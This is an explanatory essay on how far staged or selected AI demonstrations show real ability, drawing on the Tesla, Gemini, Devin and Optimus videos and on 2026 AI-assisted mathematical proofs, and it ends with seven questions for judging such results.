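Announcing a demonstration in advance doesn't make it good evidence of broader ability if the task is unrepresentative. Suppose a system can reliably do only five of the 50 tasks in an office job. A presenter could show all five live, unedited and without a failure, but the system still couldn't be relied on for the other 45.

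### Staged videos and what came of them

In 2016 Tesla released a video of a car that seemed to drive itself, with an opening caption saying that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. In July 2022 Ashok Elluswamy, who directed Tesla's Autopilot software, testified under oath that the car followed a predetermined route and that human drivers sometimes took control, according to Boing Boing (2023). The car had also hit a fence on test runs along that route, Fortune (2023) reports. Claims Journal's *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023) reports that the video showed the car stopping at a red light and pulling away on green, which Tesla's system could not do at the time.

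Elluswamy said the video was meant to show "what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could buy. The public learned all this in January 2023, more than six years after the video came out. Three years later, Brooks still described Tesla's driverless taxi service as a "facade", well behind those of Waymo and Amazon's Zoox.

In a December 2023 video, Google's Gemini model appeared to talk with a person and react to live video. The Decoder (2023) reports that there was no spoken conversation and that nothing happened in real time. Google had given the model still frames and typed prompts. According to Fortune (2023), Google executive Sissie Hsiao told a conference that the video was "completely real" because the prompts and answers were genuine and Google had disclosed that it shortened parts.

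Google's *How it's Made* (2023) explained some of the prompting methods behind the video, which let outsiders see what the model had been given. The Decoder concluded that Gemini had the underlying ability to interpret images. Four months later, though, Gizmodo found that the released product fell far short of the video. Google had exaggerated the speed and ease of the conversation much more than the model's ability to recognise what was in a picture.

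In 2024 the start-up Cognition published a video in which Devin, its coding agent, appeared to earn money by completing a job from the freelance site Upwork. Carl Brown, a veteran programmer, pointed out that Devin had not done the advertised job, and that it had created errors in its own code and then fixed them. The person who posted the job later backed Brown's account, according to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*.

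Outsiders could test Devin from December 2024, when Cognition put it on general sale for $500 a month. Three data scientists at the research lab Answer.AI gave it 20 tasks and reported 14 failures, three successes and three unclear results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). Devin had built working applications for them but struggled with tasks that seemed simpler. A programmer at Liquid AI spent $212 trying ten tasks and reported in *Testing Devin* (2024) that Devin fully completed only the simplest.

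Together, the two tests give four successes in 30 tasks, or 13%. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly have been from 5% to 30%. Even at 13%, a company that recorded 20 attempts would have a 94% chance of filming at least one success, so Cognition could probably have made an honest video.

A robot can look intelligent when a person is controlling it remotely. In January 2024 Musk posted a video of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, folding a shirt. Viewers noticed an operator's hand at the edge of the picture, and Musk acknowledged that the robot could not yet do this on its own. Such a video is fair evidence that the robot's hands can do the task, but it doesn't show that its software can.

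Remote operation also has a legitimate use in training. Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot* reports that Google DeepMind trained its robots on a mix of human remote operation, video examples and simulations, then showed them working on their own. The robots were still unreliable in July 2026. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* gives success rates of 44% for tying a rubbish bag and 40% for sealing a ziplock bag. At a 40% success rate, five filmed attempts would have a 92% chance of including at least one success.

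### Early proofs that mathematicians played down

Sceptics can also be too quick to treat a real advance as a stunt. When AI systems began to solve some of the many unsolved problems Paul Erdős left behind, mathematicians pointed out that one solution was not very different from earlier human work, The New York Times reports. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, compared the AI to "a really clever student who has memorized everything for the test". OpenAI had also given people reason for doubt by overstating GPT-5's part in solving other Erdős problems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

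With a new ability, the number and difficulty of later successes usually matter more than how impressive the first one was. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recounts that an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, and that the company released 706 significant results at once in October. Tao's description may have been accurate for the early proofs, but those proofs were a very poor guide to what AI would be doing a year later.

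### What a checked proof settles

Four results from 2026 are much harder to dismiss than any video:

- The unit distance conjecture limited how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's model proved the limit wrong. According to eWeek, it was a general-purpose model that the company was trying on a collection of Erdős problems.
- The Jacobian conjecture said that a certain simple test guarantees that a system of polynomial equations can be run backwards. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge disproved it with one of Anthropic's models.
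- The Navier–Stokes problem asked whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's agents proved that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.
- The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November, made with Claude.

Selecting the best attempt does not weaken a proof. If a thousand attempts at Navier–Stokes had failed before one worked, the theorem would be just as true. A counterexample can be even easier to check. To refute the Jacobian conjecture, one has to show that the polynomials meet its condition and that two different inputs give the same output, so the input can't be recovered from the output. Tao noted that the new counterexample was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force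 search.

Longer proofs need a program such as Lean to check that every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. The Riemann proof has 17 million lines of Lean code, probably more than people had ever written in the language. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers and announced the next day that every step was valid. Mathematicians are still checking a rival 900-page proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and first shared months earlier.

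Lean cannot check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Experts still have to check this, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. They need to read only the final statement and the definitions it uses, not all 17 million lines. Two bodies that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library endorsed the proof on 21 November, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

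Checking a proof does not show how much it cost to produce. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the winning group of about 10,000 agents took 88 hours. The company's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (pieces of text) on that problem and 300 billion on all the problems it tried. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) prices the whole run at $15 million at the public rate for GPT-6 Astra, which makes Navier–Stokes' share about $6.5 million. The model used was newer and had no public price, but Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives also put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Although that is cheap for a problem that had been open for about 90 years, it is far too expensive for ordinary research.

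You also can't tell from a proof how much people helped. OpenAI's staff told some groups of agents to look for a proof that fluids always behave smoothly and others to look for a disproof. After about 100 agents solved a related problem, the Euler equations without an outside force, the staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. They later used another AI tool to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on. The staff's role resembled a research director's and probably mattered, though the agents found the argument themselves.

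OpenAI had started the project after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. The rumour came from work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematics professor who had spent almost a year on related problems with heavy use of AI, including OpenAI's tools. OpenAI says that nobody on the project, human or agent, saw their work, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products improved its models. This affects how much credit OpenAI deserves, and perhaps how much its model could have done alone, but not whether the theorem is true.

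Alpöge also guided Claude, directing the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Few people could have given that guidance, so the Riemann proof is better evidence of what an expert can do with AI than of what AI can do alone.

It is also unclear how broad the ability is. OpenAI tried all six of the remaining Millennium problems and reported a solution to one. Staff took agents off the others once Navier–Stokes looked promising, so this is not quite a success rate of one in six. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Even within mathematics, a skilled person can explain a proof to colleagues as well as get it right. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran to over 250,000 pages,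 and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

The practical value may be small as well. Real-world uses of the Navier–Stokes proof may be years away, if they come at all, according to Kovac, in *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*

### Seven questions to ask

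These cases suggest what to ask about any impressive result:

1. Who chose the task? A problem that outsiders set years earlier is better evidence than one the company picked.
2. How many attempts were there? Without the failures, nobody can calculate a success rate.
3. Who checked the result, and could they see any human help? Tesla's viewers could not.
4. Can outsiders repeat it? Two small tests by customers revealed more about Devin than Cognition's video.
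5. Does it hold on new tasks? Success at one task may come from training for that task.
6. Does the cost fall? An ability that costs millions per use will stay rare.
7. Do later models do it routinely? This takes longest to answer, but it is the best sign of a lasting ability.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the third case below, a trial that Google DeepMind announced in November 2026. Humanoid robots from Apptronik worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. They picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, with a 96% success rate.

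| Question | Devin video | Navier–Stokes | Mercedes-Benz trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the task? | Cognition | A mathematics institute, in 2000 | The companies involved |
| How many attempts? | Unknown | One large run on several problems | Undisclosed |
| Who checked? | A critic and the client, afterwards | Lean | The companies involved |
| Can outsiders repeat it? | They tried, with 4 successes in 30 tasks | They can recheck the proof but not rerun the model | Only Google's partners have the model |
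| Does it hold on new tasks? | Rarely, in early tests | Yes, within mathematics | Unevenly |
| Does the cost fall? | $212 for one finished task in 2024 | No later figure | No figure |
| Do later models do it routinely? | Coding agents now do | Increasingly | Too early to tell |

Devin's video fails most of these tests, but the product had some value. The Liquid AI programmer kept paying for it and, in *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), advised expecting it to do 30–50% of the work on a task. In Amplifying's (2026) sample of 1,805 recent public code changes, Devin had opened only two. That count leaves out private company code, where Cognition says use grew by 50% a month for six months, or about elevenfold. Programmers now routinely give other agents the kind of work the video advertised. A staged video is good evidence that a product isn't ready, but little evidence of whether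 a better one will follow.

The Navier–Stokes result does best on who chose the task and who checked the answer, and it also does well on later results. Besides the 706 results in October, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger solution in November, with no outside force, again with a lot of help from AI. Todd counts hundreds of important problems solved by October. AI's ability to prove hard theorems is therefore lasting, though it is still unclear how much a typical proof costs.

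The Mercedes-Benz trial is better evidence than a laboratory video because the robots worked on real production lines. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that performance dropped only slightly in the move to the factory, after a few weeks of extra training. But *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) notes that the companies did not say how many attempts the robots made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran. The true success rate could plausibly be as low as 80% if the 96% means 24 successes in 25 attempts, but is probably between 95% and 97% if it means 960 in 1,000.

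Results on other tasks show fast progress but limited breadth. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the new model closed a toolbox lid 93% of the time, moved a hanging mug to a table 75% of the time and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time. The success rates for the model it replaced were 0%, 29% and 0%.

Whether a 96% success rate is good enough depends on what happens after a failure. A robot that picks a bracket every 30 seconds and fails 4% of the time makes about five mistakes an hour. If a worker can fix each one in a minute, one person could look after several robots. If each mistake stops the production line, the robot could cost more than it saves.
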